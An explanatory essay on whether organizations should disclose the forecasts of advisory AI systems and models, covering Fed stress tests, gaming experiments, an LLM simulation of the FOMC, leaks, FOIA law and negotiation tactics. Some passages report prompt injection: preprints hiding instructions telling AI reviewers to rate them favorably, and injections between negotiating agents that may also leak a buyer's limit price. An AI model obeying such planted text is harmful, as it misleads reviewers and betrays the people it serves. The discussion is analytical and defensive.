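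The board adopted the final rules, which closely follow the proposals, on September 30, 2026, again by 6 to 1, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's two latest results, so a bank that scores 3% one year and 4% the next will need a buffer of 3.5%. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* ("The Fed Passes Stress Test Reform by 6 to 1"). Banks with large trading operations will face two hypothetical market crashes each year, and the worse result will count. A hedge designed for one crash will therefore help a bank less, although banks can study the scenarios while they comment on them.

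Barr would prefer that stress test results no longer determine banks' capital requirements. The Fed would set buffers by a fixed rule, high enough to keep total capital the same, and use the test to look for weaknesses. Banks would then have much less reason to game the test, and the Fed would have no legal reason to publish the models. However, fixed buffers would fit each bank's risks less closely. The test would work much like advisory AI output.

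### A field experiment in Kenya

The stress test dispute provides no measurement of how much gaming follows when an organization reveals its model. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this in a different setting. In some countries, lenders use people's phone records to decide who gets a loan. To imitate this, the researchers built a smartphone app in Kenya that recorded how volunteers used their phones and paid them according to a model's predictions about them. Only some participants learned how the model worked.

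The researchers first paid people to change particular habits, such as how many texts they sent, to find out how hard each habit was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Simple measures, such as the average length of a call, were easier to change than complicated ones, such as how much call lengths varied. They then built a second model that put less weight on the habits people could change most easily.

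Disclosure reduced the standard model's performance by 23% on average and the gaming-resistant model's by about 8%. The drawback of a resistant model is that it makes less use of signals that are informative as long as nobody manipulates them. But an organization that expects people to learn its model, through publication or a leak, can prepare for it.

The participants were individuals playing for modest sums over a short time. Large banks have departments that work on their capital requirements, with billions of dollars at stake, so they would probably search much harder for weaknesses. But a bank can't rearrange its loans as easily as a person can send extra texts. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to stress tests, but the experiment shows that people game a real model when they learn how it works.

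### Why disclosure may do less harm than regulators fear

Computer scientists call this subject *strategic classification*, the study of how a model should sort people who will change their behavior to get a better result. One of their standard remedies is to allow for the change in advance. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose honest credit score is at least 600, and any applicant can add up to 30 points with tricks that don't make repayment more likely. If the lender announces a cutoff of 630, only applicants with honest scores of 600 or more can reach it, so the lender makes no mistakes.

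Now suppose the lender keeps the cutoff secret. An applicant with an honest score of 605 hears that a friend got a loan with 615 and raises the score only to 615, so the lender turns down someone it wanted to approve. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call this extra error the *price of opacity* and identify conditions under which it is positive, making disclosure the better policy. The argument assumes that the lender knows how far people can move their scores. If some applicants could add 80 points, a cutoff of 630 would let in people with honest scores of 550.

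Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, find a broad set of conditions in which an organization gains by revealing its algorithm, and in some cases the algorithm's predictions also improve. For example, a city's system for ranking software vendors might favor those with certified security staff and those that write long proposals, because good vendors have tended to write long ones. If the city publishes this, every vendor will write a long proposal, and length will stop being informative. The city will then have to give more weight to security staff, so vendors will have a stronger reason to hire them, which improves their service. The vendors may be worse off, since they all pay for the extra staff and still compete for the same contract.

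This benefit depends on the model including something worth improving. The Fed's models do, since a bank that makes safer loans should get a lower requirement. But the models also contain errors, and disclosure reveals those to banks too.

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can game algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. They ask how closely the things a model measures are tied to what the decision maker cares about, how easily people can change them, and whether such changes lead to wrong decisions. A vendor can't change how many years it has been in business, but it can reword a contract in an afternoon, so by these criteria the prompts behind the Department of Veterans Affairs' contract tool would be risky to publish. These criteria also suggest that publishing some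 parts of a model is much riskier than publishing others.

Randall Guynn, a lawyer who has long specialized in bank regulation, points out that gaming a stress test often looks like compliance. If a published model projects heavy losses on office loans and a bank sells its office loans to lower its requirement, the regulator may have got what it wanted. The sale is gaming only if the model exaggerates the risk of those loans or the bank replaces them with something worse. To tell the difference, the regulator needs to know how good its model is, and it may learn that from the comments of the same banks it worries will game the model.

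These arguments show that fear of gaming alone does not justify keeping a whole model secret. They are weaker for large banks than for loan applicants, because banks can change what they hold, know more about their own loans than the regulator does, and gain a lot from small errors in the models.

### Gaming an AI adviser

People may try to game an AI adviser without knowing anything about the system. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research preprints contained hidden instructions, in white or tiny text, telling AI systems to review them favorably. The researchers only had to guess that some reviewers would paste papers into a chatbot, so keeping the reviewers' prompts secret would not have stopped them.

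Publishing the whole system would still make gaming easier, in a way the older evidence doesn't capture. The Fed's models are formulas, so a bank's analysts can see which numbers matter. Nobody can read a language model that way, but a vendor with a copy can test different wordings on it. If each rewording of a weak proposal has a 5% chance of getting a favorable rating, a vendor that tests 50 versions has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works. An AI system can write the versions too, so the search takes almost no effort. A written description of the city's criteria would help much less, because the vendor couldn't use it to check its guesses.

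The winning version will work on the city's own system only if that system rates the same text consistently. It has no effect on staff who read the proposal themselves, so their judgment protects the city as long as they don't rely on the rating to decide which proposals to read.

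## Can a forecast be kept private when outsiders can build the same model?

A vendor doesn't need a copy of the city's AI system if it can build a similar one. Anyone can use capable language models, and much of what a city knows about its contracts is public. A published forecast therefore helps an adversary only to the extent that it improves on the best prediction the adversary could make without it.

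In the guard game, a forecast that is 85% accurate is worth 0.35 to an intruder who would otherwise have to guess, but only 0.05 to one who has already built a model that is right 80% of the time.

But the gap in accuracy can understate the harm if the two forecasts rest on different evidence. Suppose the intruder gains 1 from a success and loses 2 if caught, and the forecasts make their mistakes independently. The intruder's expected gain is 0.40 with its own model and would be 0.55 with the guard's forecast alone. With both, it can choose to strike only when they agree. They agree 71% of the time, and it then succeeds 96% of the time, so its expected gain is 0.62. The release therefore raises the intruder's expected gain by 0.22 instead of 0.15, because comparing the forecasts lets it skip the riskiest attempts.

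The gap also varies by reader. The city's current software vendor can see how many employees log in each day, so it may predict renewal almost as well as the city's AI system. A rival vendor without those records may do little better than guess, so it would learn much more from a published forecast.

### A simulated Federal Reserve

Outsiders work hard to predict the Federal Reserve's decisions, so those decisions are a good test of how close outside forecasts can come to a private one. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) built an AI simulation of the Fed's rate-setting committee from public information.

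For each meeting, the software collects economic data, the committee's last statement, members' recent speeches, financial news and reports on conditions in the Fed's 12 districts. It then builds a persona for each of the 12 voting members from their biographies and public remarks, giving the most weight to recent speeches. Kevin Warsh's persona, for example, is strict about inflation in principle but currently favors lower rates.

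OpenAI's GPT-4o plays every member. Each simulated member first privately names a preferred rate, with reasons and a level of confidence. The chair opens the meeting by describing the main problem without naming a rate. In the first round, members assess the economy, and junior members speak first so that senior ones don't sway them. In the second, they state the rate they now favor. The chair proposes a rate, may revise it if enough members object, and calls a vote. If a majority dissents, the median of the members' preferred rates becomes the decision.

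Kazinnik and Sinclair tested the system on the 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. Before each one they gave it the true current rate, the previous statement and the actual membership, so that errors couldn't carry over from one meeting to the next. Its predictions were off by an average of 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and it correctly classified 91% of decisions as increases, cuts or holds. But 144 of the decisions were holds, so always predicting no change would have been right 66% of the time. The 74 meetings at which the Fed changed rates are a harder test.

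| Method | Average error, all 218 meetings | Direction right, all 218 | Average error, 74 moves | Direction right, 74 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 90.8% | 12.8 | 91.9% |
| Same opinions, no discussion | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 | 90.5% |
| Always predict no change | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 | 66.2% |

The Taylor rule is a formula for setting the interest rate based on inflation and the strength of the economy. The "no discussion" row shows the results of feeding the members' initial opinions into a mathematical model of voting. This method does about as well as the full simulation, so an outsider who wants only the forecast could skip the simulated meeting.

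The system's largest errors came mainly when the Fed changed rates by unusually large amounts. In 2022 it generally predicted increases of half a point when the Fed raised rates by three-quarters of a point, and its largest error, 65.5 basis points, was on the emergency cut of March 2020.

An outsider can also use a simulation to look for ways to influence a decision. When Kazinnik and Sinclair told the simulated committee that the president was publicly demanding a full-point cut, the final rate fell by about a tenth of a point. Private pressure on the chair had no effect, because the other members voted down the chair's proposal. Real officials may not behave the way GPT-4o does when it plays them. But a vendor could test sales pitches on a simulated procurement committee in the same way, and the city couldn't prevent this by keeping its own forecast secret.

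### Did the model remember the answers?

GPT-4o's training data included many accounts of past Fed meetings, so a good score on those meetings might reflect memorization. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it to state past decisions without any economic data, it gave the correct rate change for 97% of meetings. They argue that the simulation didn't rely on this memorized information. Its average error was 8.2 basis points for the 196 meetings before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and 9.1 for the 22 afterward, a difference well within what chance would produce. The model could correctly state the outcomes of nine of the ten meetings with the largest errors, which is hard to explain if the simulation was copying memorized outcomes.

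The system's record on direction is less reassuring. For the 23 meetings from September 2023 to June 2026, nearly all of them after the training data ended, it got the direction right 18 times, or 78%, compared with 92% for earlier meetings. The Fed cut rates at six of the 23, so always predicting no change would have been right 17 times, only one fewer than the system. Memorized outcomes may not explain the drop, since the system was right only 79% of the time for the 2015 to 2019 meetings, which took place before the training data ended.

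In a March 2026 presentation, Kazinnik and Sinclair reported that the system had 77% accuracy on direction over 215 historical meetings. By July, after they had changed how the simulated committee reaches its decision, accuracy on the same meetings was 91%. The later version may be better, but repeatedly revising a system against the same meetings makes its score a less reliable guide to its accuracy on future ones.

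Similar AI models have done well on past data too. In Chan-Lau, Quach and Shi's *Forecasting Federal Fund Rates with AI* (2025), two neural networks and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had average errors of 12 to 15 basis points. But the study used revised economic figures, which the Fed didn't have when it made its decisions, and the researchers acknowledge that the language model's training data may have included those decisions.

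A test of three other language models suggests that telling them to ignore the future doesn't work well. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave the models growth, inflation and the Fed's rate as of a date such as May 2005, asked for the rate a year later, and told them to ignore anything they knew about events after May 2002. They then repeated the request with the same numbers but changed the date to 2030. A model that followed the instruction should give the same range of answers both times. They did this for 80 dates, with 100 forecasts for each version, and none of the three models passed. They warn that a model could fail for other reasons, such as treating some years differently.

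In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to forecast inflation as if it were May 2021. In 17.5% of its responses, it forecast that inflation would be 8.6% a year later. This looks like a remembered answer, because the actual figure was 8.53% and inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years.

The model also made forecasts every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, before anyone knew the outcomes. For inflation in the current month, its average squared error was 7.3 times that of a public model run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. For earlier months, which it could have memorized, the ratio was 2.2. The model got the direction of change wrong 54% of the time, compared with 24% for the earlier months.

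GPT-4 Turbo had no fresh data in that experiment, whereas the simulated committee gets new figures before every meeting. The result is therefore more a warning about tests on past data than a measure of what an outsider can achieve. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are also several generations old, so an outsider building a model today would start with a much stronger one.

### Forecasts made before the decision

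Forecasts recorded in advance avoid the memory problem, but few exist. George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* (2026) reports that the simulated committee settled on 4.42% hours before the Fed's July 2025 meeting, at which the Fed kept its range at 4.25% to 4.5%. Sinclair stresses in the article that the system is a simulator, not a forecaster.

The next published results were worse. Forecasts that Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded in April 2026 pointed to a cut that month and an increase in June, but the Fed held rates both times. A corrected version got both right, but they ran it after both decisions. Their July paper listed 3.583% for the end of that month, which counts as a hold, and the Fed held. That was easy to predict, since all 29 analysts' previews collected by Cooper (2026) in *MNI Fed Preview* expected it. The paper also listed 3.75% for September, which implied an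 increase, and the Fed raised its range to 3.75%–4%, as Rogers (2026) reported in *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, have a stronger record. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, studied Kalshi, the largest federally regulated one in the United States. At every Fed meeting since 2022, the Fed chose the outcome that Kalshi's prices had implied was most likely the day before. By that point, a leak of the decision would rarely have changed anyone's best guess. It could still have been worth money, because a trader who knew the decision could buy a contract at, say, 60 cents and collect a dollar.

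An inside forecast can be worth more the earlier a trader has it. In mid-August 2026, betting markets put the chance of a September Fed rate increase at 25% (Duprey, 2026, *The Odds for a September Fed Rate Hike Plunged to 25%*). A trader who had read an honest inside forecast of 70% then could have expected to make 45 cents on each 25-cent contract, which pays $1 if the Fed raises rates. By September 11, five days before the meeting, the odds were above 85% (Duprey, 2026, *With Just 5 Days to Next FOMC Meeting*), so even a trader certain of the increase could have made less than 15 cents per contract.

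That change in the odds doesn't prove that the Fed's staff knew better in August. New inflation figures came out in between, and the staff may not have foreseen them either. When a decision depends mostly on public data that nobody has yet, insiders can be nearly as uncertain as outsiders. Insiders probably have a larger advantage in predicting a city's contracts, which depend more on internal information.

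Prediction markets can also expose a private forecast, because an employee who knows it and buys contracts pushes up a price that everyone can see.

### Accidents and leaks

In June 2015 the Fed mistakenly posted its staff's confidential projections on its website, among the files for one of its economic models, and didn't announce the error for more than three weeks. The staff expected the policy rate to average about 0.35% in the last quarter of the year, which implied one quarter-point increase in 2015. The policymakers' median published forecast implied two. Anyone who found the file therefore had information that the public forecasts didn't show, and the Fed raised rates only once that year.

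Copies of an AI forecast can remain in a shared folder, a chat history and a software supplier's logs, and a public records request might reach any of them. An organization that discovers a leak can limit the advantage of the people who saw the forecast by publishing it. In April 2013 a Fed employee emailed the minutes of a meeting a day early to more than 100 people, including staff at large banks. The Fed found out the next morning and released the minutes five hours ahead of schedule.

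Leaks to a favored reader are harder to correct because the organization may not know what that reader learned. On October 3, 2012, Medley Global Advisors, a firm that sells policy research to investors, sent its clients confidential details of the Fed's September meeting, a day before the Fed published the minutes. Medley told them the Fed would probably begin new bond purchases in December, which it did. The clients could trade on this before others saw even the minutes.

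Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, resigned in 2017 after acknowledging that he had spoken with the Medley analyst the day before the report. Lacker said that the analyst brought up a confidential detail and that he did not decline to comment, which the analyst could have taken as confirmation. In the same way, staff who know a forecast can reveal it without stating it.

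### What silence reveals

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that refusing to disclose something can reveal it. Suppose a city's forecast of the chance that it will renew with a vendor is equally likely to be 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and the vendor asks for more money when it expects a higher figure. Suppose also that the city can prove its forecast is genuine and that publishing costs nothing. If cities never published, a vendor that heard nothing would assume the average, 70%. A city with a forecast of 50% or 60% would do better by publishing it.

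Vendors would then realize that a silent city must have a forecast of 70%, 80% or 90%, and would assume 80%. That gives the city with 70% a reason to publish too, which raises the assumption to 85%, so the city with 80% publishes as well. Only the city with 90% stays silent, so every vendor knows its forecast, a process economists call *unraveling*.

The argument assumes that the vendor knows a forecast exists. If half of all cities had no forecast, a city with a forecast of 80% or 90% could stay silent and pass for a city without one, and the vendor would assume a probability of about 74%. If nine cities in ten had a forecast, the vendor would assume about 83%, and only a city with a forecast of 90% could hide this way. Silence will therefore protect organizations less as more of them adopt AI forecasting.

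A city can avoid unraveling by committing in advance to publish none of its forecasts. That rule is hard to keep when publishing a low forecast would help in a negotiation, but one exception gives vendors a reason to wonder why the city withholds each later forecast.

People are less suspicious than the theory assumes. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, published in 2021, players who received no information didn't lower their guesses enough, so players with bad news often gained by withholding it. A vendor's experienced negotiators would probably be harder to fool than people playing a new game.

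### AI agents that give away the limit

If a city lets an AI agent negotiate for it, the forecast can also leak through the agent. Telling the agent to keep the limit price secret may not be enough, as Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment showed. Sellers may also attack the agent directly. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, describes a competition in which entrants wrote prompts for AI agents that bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. Some entrants used *prompt injection*, which means writing text that the other side's agent may mistake for an instruction from its owner.

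A separate program could hold the limit price and report to the agent only whether an offer is acceptable, so that the agent has no number to reveal. But a seller that can keep asking will still find the limit. If it lies between $50 and $500, nine yes-or-no answers will locate it to within a dollar, since each answer halves the remaining range.

Even if every "yes" is a binding purchase, the seller can start at $500 and lower the price by $10 at a time, and the first offer the program accepts will be within $10 of the limit. To do better, the buyer has to cap the number of offers the program will consider or have it turn down some prices it could afford.

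## What does keeping a forecast private cost?

A buyer that hides its limit price by refusing offers it could afford loses deals. Other losses from secrecy are harder to notice because the people who would object to them have never seen the forecast.

### Errors that outsiders can't find

ProPublica could check the Department of Veterans Affairs' contract tool because it had the code and a leaked list of flagged contracts. It found that the tool had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. If the code and the list had stayed private, no contractor or reporter could have caught the mistake.

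Even the organization using a system can miss a problem if it looks only at overall accuracy. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, also by Cofone and Strandburg, gives the example of a system that is wrong 10% of the time overall but gets 97% of cases right for one group and only 65% for another. Suppose a city's AI system advises on which bidders to trust, and is right 97% of the time about large companies and 65% of the time about small ones. If 78 of every 100 bidders are large, the overall error rate is about 10%, and a manager who looks only at that number will think the system is decent. The small companies have a reason to look more closely, but they don't know that the system exists.

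An accurate forecast of an organization's own decisions can also do harm. Cofone and Strandburg describe a hiring tool that Amazon trained on its past recruitment, which had favored men, so the tool learned to favor them too. It may have been quite good at forecasting whom Amazon would have hired, but staff who take such a forecast as advice will repeat the old pattern. Amazon found the bias through its own testing and scrapped the tool, so secrecy doesn't always prevent correction. But the public learned of the bias only when Reuters reported it in 2018.

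### Decisions that nobody can contest

The Houston school district used scores from a private company's secret formula to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge let its main claim proceed because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't independently verify.

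European law offers a way to settle such disputes without full publication. In *CK v. Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used the customer's data. If the company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

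Both cases concerned automated scores that largely determined what happened to a person. Advisory AI output is harder to challenge, because a committee can say it had other reasons. Suppose a city's system gives a software company a 5% chance of winning because it has confused the company with a bankrupt one of the same name. The committee reads 5% and spends ten minutes on the proposal. If the company saw the forecast, it could correct the error with an email. Otherwise it will learn only that it lost, and in a formal protest it can address only the reasons the city gives.

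### Secrecy as cover

Cofone and Strandburg's main argument is about who decides what stays secret. In economics, an *agent* acts on behalf of someone else, the *principal*, and often knows more and wants something slightly different. Cofone and Strandburg treat public offices as agents of the public, and private companies too when they make decisions that the law regulates in the public interest, such as hiring or lending.

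The conflict of interest begins when an office designs or buys a system. The office pays for any improvement, but many of the errors harm other people, so it will tend to spend too little on improvements or fix only the errors that get it blamed. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would occur. An analysis found between 99.4% and 99.9% of its predictions were false alarms, depending on the type of crime. Cofone and Strandburg argue that police departments complain if such a system misses a crime but not if it wrongly flags one, and that the people it wrongly flags have no say.

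The conflict continues when someone asks to see the system. Disclosure would expose the office's poor choices, but officials won't give that as their reason for secrecy. They can say instead that people would game the system, or that the software contains trade secrets. New York City's school officials gave both reasons for not explaining to parents how the city's admissions lottery worked. Without accusing them of lying, Cofone and Strandburg point out that an office with something to hide would give the same reasons, so its word alone can't show whether secrecy is justified.

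Officials can use the fear of giving the other side leverage in the same way. Suppose a city's AI system gives the current vendor a 90% chance of keeping a contract before bidding opens. The city can truthfully say that publishing the figure would raise the vendor's price. But the figure may be high because the staff have already chosen the vendor and the bidding is a formality. Rival companies and the city's auditors would want to know that.

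### How to tell a real danger from an excuse

The best reply to this argument is that some claims about gaming are true. The Kenyan volunteers gamed a real model as soon as they learned how it worked, and banks bought hedges that did little except improve their stress test results. Cofone and Strandburg accept this, and give the example of police who identify a gang's members by watching who enters its hideout. The method is very accurate but becomes worthless once the gang finds out. They also concede that a secret system that people could game is sometimes the best available, because a better one would cost too much.

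They offer an overseer several ways to test the claim. One is to make the office explain how its system meets the criteria for gaming in their 2019 paper, and why people would gain more than they lose by using the tricks.

An overseer can also ask what kinds of mistakes the system makes, since publishing its error rates doesn't help anyone game it. Suppose 1,000 vendors apply to join a city's approved list, and 600 of them deserve a place. A lenient system wrongly approves 120 vendors and wrongly rejects 12. Gaming would add to the wrong approvals, but the city already tolerates 120, so its sudden concern about a few more is suspicious. A strict system wrongly approves 8 and wrongly rejects 150. Here the fear of gaming is more believable, because the city has clearly tried to keep bad vendors out. But disclosure would also help some of the 150 good vendors correct the city's mistakes.

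If the danger seems real, the office can show the details to an auditor, an expert agency or a judge instead of the public. But as Cofone and Strandburg admit, an auditor who depends on the office for future work is an imperfect agent too.

Their tests work less well when the concern is bargaining leverage. They argue that a highly accurate system is usually safe to publish because it is hard to fool. But for a city negotiating with its vendor, an accurate forecast is the most dangerous kind, and the vendor can profit from it without fooling anybody. An overseer who doubts the city's claim needs to ask what the vendor could still do with the forecast. The answer changes once the city and the vendor have signed a contract, and a case about the Federal Reserve established that change in American law.

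### The law student and the Federal Reserve

In March 1975, David Merrill, a law student at Georgetown University, asked the Fed for records of its policy decisions from that January and February. The Fed's rate-setting committee met about once a month and gave written instructions to the official who traded government bonds for it. It published each set only after a newer one had replaced it. Merrill sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires US federal agencies to release their records unless one of nine exemptions applies.

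The Fed argued that if traders saw the current instructions, they would all rush to trade ahead of it, and interest rates would move further and faster than it wanted. It also said large investors would gain an unfair advantage because they could analyze and trade on the instructions faster than small investors. At the Supreme Court, it added that more volatile markets would make investors demand higher interest on government debt, which might cost the Treasury as much as $300 million a year.

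In *FOMC v. Merrill* (1979), the Court ruled 7 to 2 that the law could permit the delay. In its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court compared the instructions to confidential information that the government produces in awarding a contract. It held that FOIA's fifth exemption protects such information, and that the Fed could therefore wait if immediate release would "significantly harm the Government's monetary functions or commercial interests". The lower courts had never examined whether it would, so the Court sent the case back. The US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the Fed in *Merrill v. Federal Open Market Committee of the Federal Reserve System* (1981).

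The same exemption also protects the advice that officials receive before they decide, and the Court explained why this protection lasts longer. An agency may keep advice secret even after the decision, because staff might be less frank if they expected their advice to be published. It may keep its bargaining position secret only to stop the other side from exploiting it, and that reason disappears when the agency awards the contract or withdraws its offer. The US Department of Justice describes the protection in *Merrill* as short-term but sometimes essential. In 2016 Congress limited the protection for advice to 25 years.

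An AI system's forecast that a federal agency will renew a contract looks like a bargaining position, so under *Merrill* the agency could probably withhold the forecast until it signs. The argument for keeping it secret afterward is weaker than for a staff memo, because the risk of publication won't make an AI system's output less frank, although it might make the people who write its prompts less frank.

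### Who knows anyway?

Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented in *Merrill*, thought secrecy created the unfairness the Fed said it wanted to avoid. The Fed traded with about 25 dealers, roughly half of them departments of large banks. In his view, the choice was between telling everyone at once and letting the news reach the market through a few sophisticated firms. He cited the economist Milton Friedman's proposal that the committee meet on Fridays and publish its decisions by Sunday night, before anyone could trade.

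The Fed later came around to something close to this, and since February 1994 it has announced changes in its interest rate target on the day it makes them. Eric Swanson, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found in 2006 that markets and private forecasters had become less surprised by the Fed's decisions since the late 1980s. Their forecasts of growth and inflation had not improved similarly, which suggests that the Fed's openness was part of the reason. This shows that an organization can overestimate the cost of openness, though it doesn't prove that the $300 million estimate was wrong in 1979, when the Fed operated differently.

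Stevens's objection applies to any forecast that only some people can get. A vendor with a friend in the purchasing office learns things its rivals don't, as Medley's clients did in 2012, and keeping forecasts secret makes that friend more useful to the vendor.

### AI prompts as public records

A public body can't always choose to keep its AI forecasts private. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers whatever staff generate with AI for their work, and the prompts they used, if the body holds a record, according to *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees the act. An automatically saved chat history counts as a record.

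An early test involved Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. In January 2025, someone requested a full export of his ChatGPT history. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused in February because the export mixed personal and official exchanges, and separating them would have taken more work than the Freedom of Information Act requires, according to its *FOI2025-00038* (2025). On March 11, the department granted a narrower request for what Kyle had asked as a minister, according to its *FOI2025-00120* (2025). City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reported that he had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would reach a wide audience, and what words such as "antimatter" meant. The release surprised one data expert, who thought it could set a precedent across government.

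These questions were harmless, but a vendor could make the same request about a purchasing manager's chats. The city could refuse if release would harm its commercial interests, though under British law it must normally show that the public interest favors secrecy. The vendor can ask only for what the city already holds, so it can't make the city run a new forecast. AI also makes such requests easy to write, and the ICO published *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026) in response to a growing number of AI-generated requests.

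Officials who worry about requests may switch to tools that keep no history. That would protect their forecasts from vendors, but auditors couldn't see them either, and without a record the city couldn't check whether the forecasts were any good.

### France bans predictions about judges

Some institutions want to stop outsiders from forecasting their decisions. In 2016, France passed a law to publish court rulings as open data. That year Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and programmer, used rulings to compare how often individual judges rejected appeals against deportation orders, and found large differences.

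In March 2019 France made it a crime to reuse the names of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict how they do their jobs. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The ban applies to private use as well as publication, although published analyses are much easier to detect. France's Constitutional Council, which reviews new laws, accepted the ban, reasoning that profiles of judges could lead to pressure on them or to litigants choosing their court strategically.

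If a published profile shows that one judge in a city rejects 90% of a certain kind of claim and another rejects 30%, claimants' lawyers will try hard to get the second judge. A judge who reads the profile might also start ruling closer to the average or to the prediction.

If two judges treat similar cases very differently, the public has good reason to want to know. In a 2019 blog post, *France Criminalises Research on Judges*, the legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen argued that the French law threatens legitimate academic study. The ban also doesn't affect what lawyers know privately. A lawyer who has argued fifty cases before a judge has a good idea of how that judge rules, and clients who can afford that lawyer benefit from it. Someone who has never been to court would have gained the most from a published analysis.

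The ban concerns people whose impartiality matters more than their bargaining position, so it is a poor model for a purchasing office. It also applies only to the use of names, so companies can still sell software that estimates a case's likely outcome from its facts.

### What an organization loses when nobody understands it

Secrecy can also hurt the organization directly, as when banks that can't predict a stress test give up sound loans. Negotiation experiments provide an example closer to the city's contract. Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, found that negotiators expected to do worse if they revealed the date by which they had to finish, but did better when they revealed it.

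Suppose a vendor opens at $560,000 and a city at $440,000, and each plans to move $10,000 a day, so they would meet at $500,000 after six days. The city's authority to sign expires in three days, after which there can be no contract. If the city keeps this secret, the vendor will have come down only to $530,000 by the third day, and the city has to pay that. If the city reveals the deadline, the vendor also has to hurry. Both sides then move $20,000 a day and meet at $500,000, so secrecy would have cost the city $30,000.

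People tend to overlook the pressure a deadline puts on the other side. *Myopic perception of having a deadline in negotiations* (2015) proposes that this is partly due to the order of questions, because people who first estimate the price they will get then judge the deadline mainly by its effect on themselves.

A follow-up experiment varied the time pressure, whether the other side knew about it, and the quality of each side's alternatives to a deal. According to *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, which appears to be an early version of a 2008 paper by Francesca Gino and Don Moore, revealing a deadline helped negotiators whether their alternatives were weak or strong. This result deserves less weight because Moore has stated that Gino collected and analyzed the data, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after finding that she had committed research misconduct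 in other papers, which she denies.

A final deadline binds both sides, because when it passes the vendor loses the sale and the city loses the software. If the vendor learns the city's limit price instead, it knows how much more it can ask for and is under no added pressure to agree. Esade's *Tik tok tactics* similarly distinguishes deadlines, which hurt everyone involved, from the cost of time, which can fall mostly on one side. If the city could still sign after its planned moving date but would have to pay $5,000 a day to keep its old system running, the vendor could let the date pass and wait for a better offer. An AI forecast that the city will probably sign by June 30 is therefore safe to reveal only if the city really can't sign in July.

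Even shared interests can be risky to reveal. *The first-mover disadvantage* (2014) reports two experiments on first offers that reveal that both sides want the same thing on some issue. Going first usually helps a negotiator, but here it backfired because the other side could exploit what it had learned. If a city publishes a forecast that it will choose a March start, a vendor that also prefers March can pretend the date is difficult and ask for more money to agree to it.

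## When should an advisory AI system's forecasts stay private?

A deadline that is safe to reveal in one negotiation can be costly to reveal in the next, so an organization needs a way to compare what it would gain from publishing a forecast with what it would lose. A simple test is to publish when

G > S × (q₁ − q₀).

G is the gain from publication, which can come from lower bids, better planning by suppliers, or outsiders catching mistakes. S is the stake, or how much more the organization loses when a reader predicts its decision correctly than when the reader gets it wrong. The last term is the accuracy that publication adds, where q₀ is how often the reader would be right without the forecast and q₁ is how often with it.

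Suppose a software vendor can charge a city $60,000 more if it correctly expects a renewal. The vendor can already predict renewals with 80% accuracy from its usage records, and the city's forecast would raise that to 90%. Publishing the forecast then costs the city $6,000 on average, so a gain of $10,000 from keeping a rival interested would justify it. If the vendor had no records and could only guess, publishing would add 40 points of accuracy and cost $24,000. That is more than the $10,000 gain, so the city should keep the forecast private.

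The formula can underestimate the harm from publishing when a reader combines the forecast with its own model and acts only when the two agree. The stake is negative when the organization wants the reader to guess right, as with the supplier loading a truck for one of two warehouses. In that case, publishing helps the organization even if G is zero.

### Estimating the numbers

Few organizations know any of these figures, but they can often find limits for them. If a city expects to pay $500,000 and would pay at most $580,000, it can lose at most $80,000, whether the vendor takes all of that or asks for too much and loses the deal.

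To estimate q₀, the city can ask an analyst with only public information and a good AI model to predict 50 past renewals, then compare the results with its own system's record. The renewals should be recent enough that the models can't have memorized the outcomes. To estimate the whole cost directly, the city can ask experienced purchasing staff to play the vendor in a mock negotiation and show the forecast to half of them. The difference in price between the two groups is a rough measure of the leverage the forecast gives the vendor.

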